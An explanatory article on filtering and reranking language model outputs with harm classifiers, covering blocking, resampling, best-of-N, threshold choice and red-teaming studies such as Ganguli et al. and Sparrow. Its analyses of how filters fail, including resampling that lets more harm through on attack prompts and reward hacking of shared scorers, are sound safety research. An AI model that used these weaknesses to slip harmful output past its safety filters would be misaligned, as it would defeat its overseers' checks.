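# Filtering and reranking language model outputs with harmlessness classifiers at deployment

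## What does it mean to filter or rerank a model's answers for safety?

Filtering and reranking are ways to make a language model safer after training, without changing the model itself. Before the user sees an answer, a second model, usually a smaller one, scores it on the server of the company that runs the language model. The server can then withhold an answer with a bad score, have the original model generate another, or collect several answers and send only the best. Developers of machine translation and other language software have long used reranking widely, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

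A single request passes through three parts of such a system. First, the generator, the language model whose answers need checking, writes an answer to the user's message. A scorer then evaluates the message and the answer together, since a sentence that is harmless after one question can be dangerous after another. Finally, a rule, often a few lines of ordinary code, turns the score into an action. Because the rule is separate from the scorer, the same verdict can lead to different actions. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks answers still in progress and outputs a short verdict (safe, uncertain or unsafe) followed by its evidence. The serving system can then stop the answer, replace the rest of it with a refusal, or limit the generator to general safety information.

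Filtering and reranking don't change the generator's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but they do require an extra component. *RISA* (2026) lists Llama Guard, the OpenAI Moderation API and NeMo Guardrails as examples, and notes that each needs a separate model, service or policy runtime.

Choosing among answers is useful only because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The server draws one at random according to those probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. An early draw can change the whole answer, because the text that follows "Sure" is very different from the text that follows "Sorry".

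Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much the safety of a model's answers depends on random sampling. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling and the hardware. At temperature zero, where sampling should involve no chance, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0.

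Roughly three in four prompts got the same label every time, so drawing a second response for them changes little. If the generator refuses all 20 times, a filter has no harmful answer to block, and if it always complies, drawing again only produces another harmful answer. Labels varied most where it is unclear what counts as harmful. For 89% of copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts varied that much. These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may be more consistent, or may be inconsistent on different prompts.

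### Three rules applied to the same four answers

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the generator would produce the four answers below, in this order. The scorer gives each answer a probability of being harmful. The answers and scores are invented. The threshold, the score at which an answer counts as harmful, is 0.5.

| Draw | Content of the answer | Harm score | Blocking | Resampling | Reranking (N = 4) |
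|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amounts, and a way to fill a closed room with the gas | 0.91 | Withhold, send fallback | Reject, draw again | Pass over |
| 2 | The dangerous pairs, with the effects of the gas in some detail | 0.38 | No draw | Send | Pass over |
| 3 | The dangerous pairs, with advice on ventilation and first aid | 0.12 | No draw | No draw | Pass over |
| 4 | A refusal to discuss chemicals | 0.02 | No draw | No draw | Send |

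Blocking draws one answer and checks it. In this example the answer fails, so the user gets the fallback, which is whatever the system sends in place of a rejected answer, in the simplest case a stock refusal. The user asked a reasonable question and gets no useful answer, although the generator could have produced a good one. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, also point out that this kind of gate stops an answer but does not determine what the model should write instead. *SafeSpec* (2026) makes the criticism more sharply for cases where the guard model wrongly rejected the answer. The paper proposes its own resampling method, so it is not a neutral source, but this criticism is hard to dispute.

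Resampling generates answers until one passes or the system reaches a limit on the number of tries. In the example, the second answer scores 0.38, which is under the threshold, so the server sends it. The third answer would have been safer and arguably more useful, but the generator never writes it because resampling stops at the first acceptable answer. With a threshold of 0.3, the server would have rejected the second answer too and sent the third. If every try fails, the user gets the fallback after a longer wait.

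Reranking, also known as best-of-N, generates a fixed number N of answers and returns the one with the best score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists it among the most widely used methods of aligning a model at inference time. In the example, it picks the fourth answer, which avoids harm by not engaging with the question. A scorer that measures only harm will tend to favour such evasive answers whenever the generator produces one. Reranking also generates all four answers for every request, even a harmless one, whereas resampling usually stops after one answer.

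Plain reranking has no threshold, so if all four answers had scored above 0.9, the server would still have sent the one with the lowest score. A designer can also combine filtering and reranking, for example by discarding every candidate above the threshold and ranking the rest.

### Harm classifiers and harmlessness reward models

The scores in the table came from a harm classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful under a stated policy. It is trained on individually labeled texts. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models trained on samples labeled safe, unsafe or controversial. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that such guard models typically learn to output a single verdict token after processing a conversation. The probability of that token can serve as the score.

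A harmlessness reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another AI system, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the less harmful one. Training then adjusts the model so that the preferred answer gets the higher score, typically with the Bradley-Terry objective, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes as the usual choice. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model treats the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

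$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, which gives the first answer an 82% chance of being preferred. Scores of −3.0 and −4.5 also differ by 1.5 and give the same 82%, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference to training. As a result, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out, a Bradley-Terry model can show which of two answers is better but not whether either is good enough.

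This doesn't affect reranking, which needs only the order of the scores. It is a problem for blocking and resampling, which compare the score with a fixed threshold, because the training doesn't ensure that a score of 1.0 means the same degree of harm on two different prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* addresses this by adding an outside option to the comparisons, so that judges can reject the answers offered. A score of zero then marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A classifier doesn't have this problem, and its probabilities can be used both to rank answers and to filter them.

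Even so, a classifier score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% probability. *Safety Reconstructed* reports the expected calibration error of two guard models, which is the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of those verdicts that are correct. The gap was 0.138, or about 14 percentage points, for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for the guard model the paper proposes. With gaps this large, a designer has to set the threshold by testing it on labelled examples.

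### Where to put the threshold

A scorer can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful answers that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it rejects. If a scorer lets through 8 of the 100 harmful answers in a test set and rejects 30 of the 1,000 harmless ones, its miss rate is 8% and its false-alarm rate is 3%. Of the 122 answers rejected in this test, 92 were harmful, but on a public service where harmful answers are rare, most of the answers the same scorer rejected would be harmless.

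Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter, so it misses less unsafe text but raises more false alarms. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that screens the user's prompt before the generator runs, but the threshold works the same way for answers. After training the classifier on 1,664 examples, the designers used 348 others to choose a threshold of 0.43, which balanced catching unsafe prompts against false alarms on safe ones. They kept a second threshold of 0.35 for deployments where catching more unsafe prompts is the priority. The rule also sends a prompt to review when no class has a probability above 0.55.

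How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback, which need not be a refusal. Anthropic runs classifiers around several of its Claude models, and its *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can send a declined request to another Claude model. When a biology request triggers the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses Opus 5, which is generally capable but less so in biology. This still gives students with innocent questions an answer while reducing how much help malicious users get.

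### Training the generator instead

The main alternative is refusal training, which changes the generator's weights so that it declines harmful requests itself. Einbinder and colleagues write that developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to steer it towards answers people prefer. They object that this is expensive, can erode the model's general abilities, and needs repeating whenever the base model or the objective changes. An operator can change a filter's threshold without retraining anything. But a filter only screens answers on the server that runs it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the generator without one.

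From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a classifier blocked an answer or the model itself refused. Anthropic distinguishes the two but reports both to developers under the same stop reason, "refusal", and only a further field identifies the classifier. Most public systems now use both methods, which researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind were already comparing in 2022.

The term "rejection sampling" blurs the distinction because it is used for three different procedures. In statistics, it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample from and keeping only the draws that pass a test, which is what resampling does. Some papers use it for best-of-N, and it is also the name of a training method. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this method as generating perhaps 10 to 30 completions for each of many prompts, scoring them with a reward model,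 and fine-tuning the generator on the best ones. The selection happens before release and changes the model's weights. Best-of-N also generates and scores completions but leaves the weights unchanged, so the server has to repeat the work for every request.

A trainer selecting completions also faces a choice that doesn't arise when a user is waiting for a single answer. In Lambert's worked example, there are five prompts with four scored completions each, and the trainer can keep either the best completion for each prompt or the five highest-scoring completions overall. The second option takes two completions from the third prompt and none from the fifth. With only one prompt, both options pick the same completion.

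### An early system: LaMDA

Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, combined most of these elements in 2022. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) credited earlier chatbot work that had trained separate layers to detect unsafe output. They instead fine-tuned a single model both to write responses and to predict a rating when the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", followed a response. Since the model had already processed the conversation and the candidate response, scoring it took only a few more tokens.

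Crowdworkers provided the ratings. Some held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, which were natural, on sensitive topics, or deliberate attempts to provoke it. Others checked each response against a list of safety objectives, and a response counted as safe if at least two of three raters found no violation of any given objective. Because these labels applied to single responses, LaMDA's safety scorer was a harm classifier in the sense above, except that a high score meant safe.

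At serving time the system discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the survivors by quality, using the sum

$$3 \cdot P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and sent the top one. Safety worked as a bar to clear and had no further influence on the ranking. The triple weight on sensibleness could favour a bland reply: one with probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.15, just ahead of a livelier one with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, which scores 3.1.

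Thoppilan and colleagues reported that LaMDA's responses were clearly safer than the pre-trained model's, although still less safe than responses written by crowdworkers. Their comparison does not separate the effect of filtering at serving time from the effect of changing the model's weights. The team had also run the same scorers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept 800,000, and fine-tuned the generator on them. The pre-trained baseline already chose among 16 candidates, but by likelihood and length, without regard to safety.

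## How much harm does a filter remove, and when does resampling make things worse?

LaMDA's evaluation did not establish the effect of a filter on its own. For a given prompt, that effect depends on three numbers: the probability $p$ that the generator's answer is harmful, the scorer's miss rate $m$, and its false-alarm rate $f$. The simplest case assumes that the draws are independent and that $m$ and $f$ are the same for every prompt. Real systems violate both assumptions, but this case already shows the main effect.

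Under blocking, the user gets a harmful answer only if the generator writes one and the scorer misses it, so the harm rate is

$$pm$$

The false-alarm rate doesn't appear. It affects only how many users get the fallback, a share equal to $p(1-m) + (1-p)f$.

Under resampling, each draw can end in three ways. A harmful answer passes with probability $pm$, a harmless answer passes with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$, and otherwise the scorer rejects the draw and the server starts again. Without a limit on the number of draws, some answer eventually passes. The probability that it is harmful is the harmful share of the answers that pass:

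$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The denominator is the probability that a single draw passes. Call it $s$. If the server gives up after $N$ draws and sends the fallback, the harm rate is

$$\frac{pm}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same expression for systems that select correct answers to maths and coding problems. There, the fraction at the front of the expression is an upper limit on accuracy, however many answers are drawn. For harm, it is an upper limit on the harm rate, and every extra draw brings the rate closer to that limit.

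### One filter, two prompts

In this example, a scorer with $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$ screens a generator's answers to two prompts. On an ordinary prompt, 5% of the answers are harmful, and on an attack prompt, the wording raises that share to 95%. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the percentages below follow from the formulas.

| Limit on draws | Ordinary prompt: harmful | Ordinary prompt: fallback | Attack prompt: harmful | Attack prompt: fallback |
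|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (blocking) | 0.50% | 9.25% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 0.86% | 17.6% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 0.01% | 30.6% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 0.55% | about 0 | 61.0% | 8.5% |
| None | 0.55% | 0 | 66.7% | 0 |

On the ordinary prompt, blocking turns away more than 9% of users, most of whom would have received a harmless answer. Resampling serves nearly all of them and adds only 0.05 percentage points of harm. On the attack prompt, switching from blocking to resampling raises the share of requests that get a harmful answer from about one in ten to two in three, even though the scorer and its error rates stay the same.

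Each draw has the same probability $pm$ of producing a harmful answer that gets past the scorer, so the harm rate under resampling is $pm$ multiplied by the average number of draws. The server needs an average of 1.1 draws for the ordinary prompt and 7 for the attack prompt, because the scorer correctly rejects most answers to the attack prompt. Each rejection leads to another draw, which may produce a harmful answer that passes. A user who resubmits a blocked request causes the same effect, even if the server never redraws.

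Unlimited resampling multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $m/(1-f)$, which here divides them by 9.5. On the attack prompt, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 2 to 1. Blocking instead divides the probability of a harmful answer by 10, whatever the starting odds. The two methods therefore give almost the same harm rate when harmful answers are rare, but very different rates when they are nearly certain. With these error rates, once more than about 53% of the generator's answers are harmful, the harm rate with unlimited resampling is at least twice as high as with blocking.

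Resampling always lets through at least as much harm as blocking, but less than no filter if the scorer passes harmful answers less often than harmless ones. On the attack prompt, resampling reduces harm from 95% to 67%. Blocking reduces it to 9.5%, and to match that, an unlimited resampler would need a scorer with a miss rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%.

### How many draws to allow

A server doesn't know $p$ before it answers, but a rejection is evidence about it. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is an attack and the rest are ordinary. The probability that a prompt is an attack is then 8.6% after one rejection, 46% after two, and 89% after three, so most fourth draws are for attack prompts.

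The value of another draw therefore falls quickly. If a harmless answer counts as 1, the fallback as 0, and a harmful answer as $-C$, the first draw is worth making in this mixture of prompts as long as $C$ is below about 150. The break-even point is about 65 for the second draw, 11 for the third, and less than 2 for the fourth. A designer who considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad as a harmless one is good should block after the first failure. At a ratio of 50, one redraw is justified. It would cut the share of users who get the fallback from 10% to 1.6%, but raise the share of all prompts that get a harmful answer from 0.59% to 0.72%. Unlimited resampling would raise that share to 1.2%, with more than half of the harmful answers coming from the 1% of prompts that are attacks.

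This reasoning adapts a model from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, in which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models writing code. They scored each program with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should, and used a larger hidden set of tests to find passing programs that were wrong. They generated 200 programs per task with models of that period, such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, and varied the penalty for a wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even when computation was treated as free. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero.

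The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later draws went mainly to hard tasks, where most programs were wrong. Within a single task, draws are independent, so with $p$, $m$ and $f$ fixed, an answer that passes on the tenth draw is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first.

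Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took for the automatic check to pass at least one solution and fail at least one, then had human experts mark a sample of the passing solutions. Among passing solutions, 28% were wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

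Neither experiment involved harmful text or prompts chosen by attackers, so the size of the effect may well differ for safety. The direction should be the same, since the effect requires only that prompts vary in difficulty and that the scorer sometimes makes mistakes. I expect both conditions to hold for any real scorer.

### Reranking fails when every candidate is harmful

Plain reranking has no threshold, so it fails whenever all $N$ candidates are harmful, which happens with probability $p^N$. Even a perfect scorer, one that ranks every harmless answer above every harmful one, can't prevent this. On the attack prompt with 16 candidates, the probability is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. Blocking with the flawed scorer let through only 9.5%. Getting the perfect reranker's failure rate below 1% would take 90 candidates for every request. Adding a threshold would take much less computation, because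 a perfect scorer could then withhold the answer in the 44% of cases where all 16 candidates are harmful.

The result is worse with the flawed scorer. A reranker that uses only the scorer's pass or fail verdicts and breaks ties at random sends a harmful answer 69% of the time, compared with 61% for resampling with 16 draws. The difference comes from the 8.5% of cases in which no draw passes. Resampling sends the fallback in those cases, while the reranker sends one of the failed answers, which is nearly always harmful.

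Most scorers give graded scores, and Iyengar shows that as $N$ grows, the success rate of picking the top-scoring answer approaches the share of good answers among those with the very highest scores. A scorer that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate among those top-scoring answers. In Iyengar's comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, picking the candidate with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when language models judged each candidate as acceptable or not. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same combined score gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

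Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of resampling and best-of-N on a given prompt depends on the shape of the scorer's ROC curve. This curve plots the share of good answers that pass against the share of bad answers that pass at every threshold. For the same amount of computation, resampling is more accurate than best-of-N, but with unlimited computation the two reach the same accuracy. The paper also shows that performance with few samples generally doesn't predict performance with many, so testing a reranker with 4 candidates doesn't reliably show how it will perform with 64.

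More candidates can even reduce the quality of the selected answer. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring candidate is often one whose score overstates its quality. The paper proves that, under common conditions, the selected answer's true quality either moves in one direction as the number of candidates, $N$, grows or changes direction exactly once. In the harmful case, quality peaks and then falls while the score keeps rising. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly defend best-of-N selection. They find it optimal under mild conditions if a designer tunes $N$ well and measures success by how often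 judges prefer the selected answer. They agree that a large $N$ still risks selecting overrated answers.

### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes which answers users see, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the whole system sends it, then

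$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over the answers the system sends, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if selection has changed nothing. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that the divergence should be kept small because a small value implies that the system largely keeps the generator's abilities.

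For resampling the calculation takes one line. Provided the scorer always gives the same verdict on the same answer, resampling removes the rejected answers and scales up the rest by the same factor, $1/s$. The logarithm is then the same for every answer that passes, and the divergence is

$$-\log s$$

On the ordinary prompt, $s$ is 0.9075, which gives 0.10 nats, compared with 0.1425 and 1.95 nats on the attack prompt. A limit on the number of draws doesn't change these values for the answers that pass, since it only adds cases where the user gets the fallback.

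For best-of-N, replace each answer's score by its rank $u$ among all the answers the generator could give, on a scale from 0 to 1. One random draw has a uniformly distributed rank, and the highest of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If ties never occur, the divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, the result is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

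The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, though researchers had often stated it as an equality. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one with probability $1/2^N$, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as $N$ increases. Resampling with a perfect scorer that accepts half of all draws also gives $\log 2$.

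The bound is inexact when the generator can repeat answers. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the gap between the bound and the true value is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which for 16 candidates is $480\delta$. This gap is tiny for long answers with many possible wordings, but if the generator often gives the same short refusal, the true divergence can be well below the bound of 1.84 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to several other measures of how much two distributions differ.

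The bound for best-of-N does not depend on $p$ or the scorer's error rates. Reranking 16 varied candidates moves the output by close to 1.84 nats whether the prompt is a request for a cake recipe or an attack, whereas resampling barely changes the output on the ordinary prompt. A large divergence does not show that the output is safe, since unlimited resampling on the attack prompt moves the output by 1.95 nats and still leaves two thirds of the answers harmful.

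### Where the formulas break

The 67% figure assumes that the scorer's misses are independent from draw to draw. Suppose instead that the scorer misses every harmful answer on one attack prompt in ten and catches every one on the other nine. The average miss rate is still 10%, and blocking still lets through 9.5%. Unlimited resampling now also lets through about 9.5%, because on nine prompts out of ten no harmful answer can pass, and the server finds a harmless one after about 21 draws on average. Shared errors therefore make resampling less harmful on average than the 67% figure suggests. They also concentrate the harm, since on the prompts where the scorer fails, the user gets a harmful answer 95% of the time under either method.

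Adding more scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

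Low diversity among the samples causes a different problem. For roughly three prompts in four, every draw from Larsen's small models got the same label, so $p$ may be close to 0 or 1 for many prompts. In the extreme case, 95% of attack prompts always produce harmful answers and 5% never do. If the wording varies enough for the scorer's errors to be independent, 16 draws let through harm 77% of the time, compared with 61% in the original example. If the generator repeats itself word for word, the scorer gives every draw the same score, and resampling lets through harm 9.5% of the time, the same as blocking, with up to 16 times the computation. For a reranker with a perfect scorer, the failure rate rises from 44% to 95% whether or not the wording varies.

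The same gap appears in measurements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, solves problems in one maths benchmark 27% of the time on average. The rates Iyengar reports for individual problems imply that ten tries would produce at least one correct solution for 61% of the problems. The figure would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

Error rates also vary with the prompt, often in ways that increase harm. An attack that disguises harmful content may raise the miss rate $m$ along with $p$. If $m$ rises to 40%, the harm rate is 38% under blocking and 89% under unlimited resampling. False alarms don't appear in the blocking formula, but they raise the harm rate under resampling because harmless answers pass less often. On an ordinary question about a sensitive subject, a false-alarm rate of 50% leaves the harm rate at 0.5% under blocking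 but raises it to about 1% under resampling. Ranking the answers that pass by a second score, such as helpfulness, can change the harmful share again.

A designer therefore can't take $m$ and $f$ from a general test set and expect the formulas to hold for a particular kind of request. It isn't safe to have another language model do the grading either. When Rao and colleagues had two models repeat the experts' work on the hardest group of problems, the models marked 13% and 24% of the passing solutions as wrong, compared with 49% for the experts.

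A filter's error rates can also change when the generator changes. In Iyengar's data on short programming tasks, a fixed set of tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Similarly, with 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. Setting a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed the difference. A company that upgrades its generator but keeps the old threshold may have a filter whose miss rate nobody has measured.

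## Is choosing among answers as safe as training the model to refuse?

The formulas so far assume a fixed generator, so they can't show whether a developer would do better to change it. Finding out requires an experiment in which people attack both kinds of system. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues ran one at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They recruited 324 US crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make an AI assistant say offensive or harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, but about 50 workers made roughly 80% of these.

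The workers talked with four types of model, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and didn't know which model they were talking to. The first was a plain language model with one example dialogue in its prompt. The second had 14 in its prompt, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third, the reranking system, drew 16 answers from this prompted model and ranked them with a harmlessness preference model of the same size. The fourth also started from the prompted model but was trained with reinforcement learning to score higher on the preference model.

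At each turn the workers saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. The reranking system showed them the two least harmful of its 16 answers, so they could always choose the second best. A system that sends only the top answer might have been slightly harder to attack. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Ganguli and colleagues also scored every answer with the preference model and kept the lowest score from each conversation.

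By the workers' own ratings, the reranking system was the hardest to attack at every size, and size made no clear difference for any type of model. The 14 example dialogues didn't help either, which surprised the researchers. By the preference model's score, reranking also worked well but did not improve with size, while the reinforcement-trained models did improve and matched it at 52 billion parameters. Both methods still let through many harmful answers. The reranking system also tended to give evasive answers, which Ganguli and colleagues think may explain why it was so hard to attack.

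### Selecting and measuring with the same score

The paper's abstract presents the improvement with size as a main finding, but it appears in only one of the two measures, the harmlessness preference model's score. That model also ranked the 16 answers and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues trained it in three sizes, all on the same comparisons.

A reranking system will almost always look safer when it is measured by the same score it uses to select answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the average score even if the score has nothing to do with harm. Suppose instead that the score is the answer's true harmlessness plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed and equally variable. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The selected answer's score then rises by an average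 of 2.5 standard deviations of true harmlessness, but its true harmlessness rises by only 1.25. The other half of the increase arises because the selected answers tend to be ones whose error raised their score.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since it also rewards answers that score higher than they should. A larger model may be better at finding such answers. Ganguli and colleagues note that they expected a model trained to maximise this measure to do well on it.

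The workers' ratings are better evidence that reranking worked because they don't depend on the preference model, but they are noisy. Three reviewers re-rated 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the reinforcement-trained one. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker gave a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this unreliable, a modest improvement with model size could easily go unnoticed.

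The design also favoured reranking because the preference model was trained on attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, which also generated the answers for the largest reranking system. Reinforcement learning moves the generator away from the kind of answers the preference model was trained on. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, with a preference model from 2022, workers found it harder to get harmful answers from a system that ranked 16 candidates than from a model trained on the same scores. It left open whether training would match reranking in larger models.

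### Sparrow used both methods

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind relied on people for both of their main measures in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Their agent, Sparrow, was a version of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that could search the web. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice.

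In the safety test, each participant talked with the agent and tried to make it break one assigned rule, then judged whether it had. In the helpfulness test, raters chose between the agent's answer and the answers of two prompted versions of Chinchilla, one that always searched the web and one that never did.

Reinforcement learning used two reward models. One predicted which answer people would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that the agent had broken a given rule. At serving time, the same models ranked eight candidate answers, four written with search results and four without. The variant that combined reinforcement learning with this reranking did best on both tests and broke the rule in 8% of the adversarial conversations.

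Glaese and colleagues call reranking and training complementary, but their evidence for reranking is clearer on popularity than on rule-breaking. They report that reranking consistently made answers more popular with raters, whether the generator was prompted, fine-tuned on examples or trained by reinforcement learning. They credit both kinds of training with reducing rule-breaking compared with the prompted model. The combined system broke rules least often overall, but the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reranking, because even the baseline for reinforcement learning ranked two candidates to decide whether to search.

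Neither method made Sparrow better at avoiding stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect several causes, including persuasive search results and raters who had never worked with the rules. They had also collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. A reward model trained on few examples of insults will be equally unreliable for training and for choosing among finished answers.

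### Why training and reranking can share errors

In its usual form, reinforcement learning maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If the original generator writes answer $y$ to a prompt with probability $\pi(y)$ and the answer's score is $r(y)$, the ideal result of this training is a generator with probabilities

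$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the probabilities of any two answers with the same score by the same factor, so a harmful answer that the scorer mistakes for a harmless one gains proportionally as much as the harmless answers do.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 answers to a prompt are harmless, 18 are harmful in ways the scorer detects, and 2 are harmful in ways it misses. Suppose also that the scorer never flags a harmless answer, and that training makes the 18 detectable answers 20 times rarer relative to the rest. These numbers are invented, and the results are calculated from the formula.

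| System | Harmful answers sent | Users who get the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 20% | 0 |
| Blocking | 2.0% | 18% |
| Training against the scorer | 3.5% | 0 |
| Training, then blocking with the same scorer | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Training, then blocking with an independent scorer | 0.35% | 3.1% |

The independent scorer also misses 10% of harmful answers, but its misses are unrelated to the original scorer's. Used after training, it cuts harm by a factor of ten, while the original scorer cuts it by less than a third, because most of the harmful answers that remain are ones the original scorer misses.

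Training the model with a scorer and then blocking with the same scorer lets through slightly more harm than blocking alone. As with resampling, accepted answers replace rejected ones, and a few of them are harmful answers that the scorer misses. But far fewer users get the fallback.

Real training can turn out safer or less safe than this ideal. A generator generalises from its training examples, so it may learn to refuse a whole class of requests, including some where the scorer would have missed the harm. It may also comply with a harmful request unlike anything in its training, and then even the old scorer is useful because it examines the answer itself.

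The gains in score from training and reranking can still add up when both use the same scorer. If the scores of a generator's answers are normally distributed, the ideal training above raises their average and leaves their spread unchanged, so picking the best of 16 adds as much to the score after training as before. In practice, reinforcement learning tends to make a generator's answers more alike, which leaves a reranker with less variety to choose from.

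### Checking with a second preference model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether training exploits a scorer's errors. They split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained generators of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to score highly on one preference model, and checked the results with the other.

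The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the second model, which was trained on similar data. Some of the generator's gains were therefore specific to the model it was trained against. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

The gap probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and the same interface, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two preference models may share failures. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, the score rose by 2.5 but true harmlessness rose by only 1.25. A second scorer whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the first's would show a rise of 2.25, so comparing the two scores would reveal only 0.25 of the 1.25 overstatement. Human judges are a stronger check. When crowdworkers compared versions of a generator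 from different points in training, their preferences did not match the preference models' predictions.

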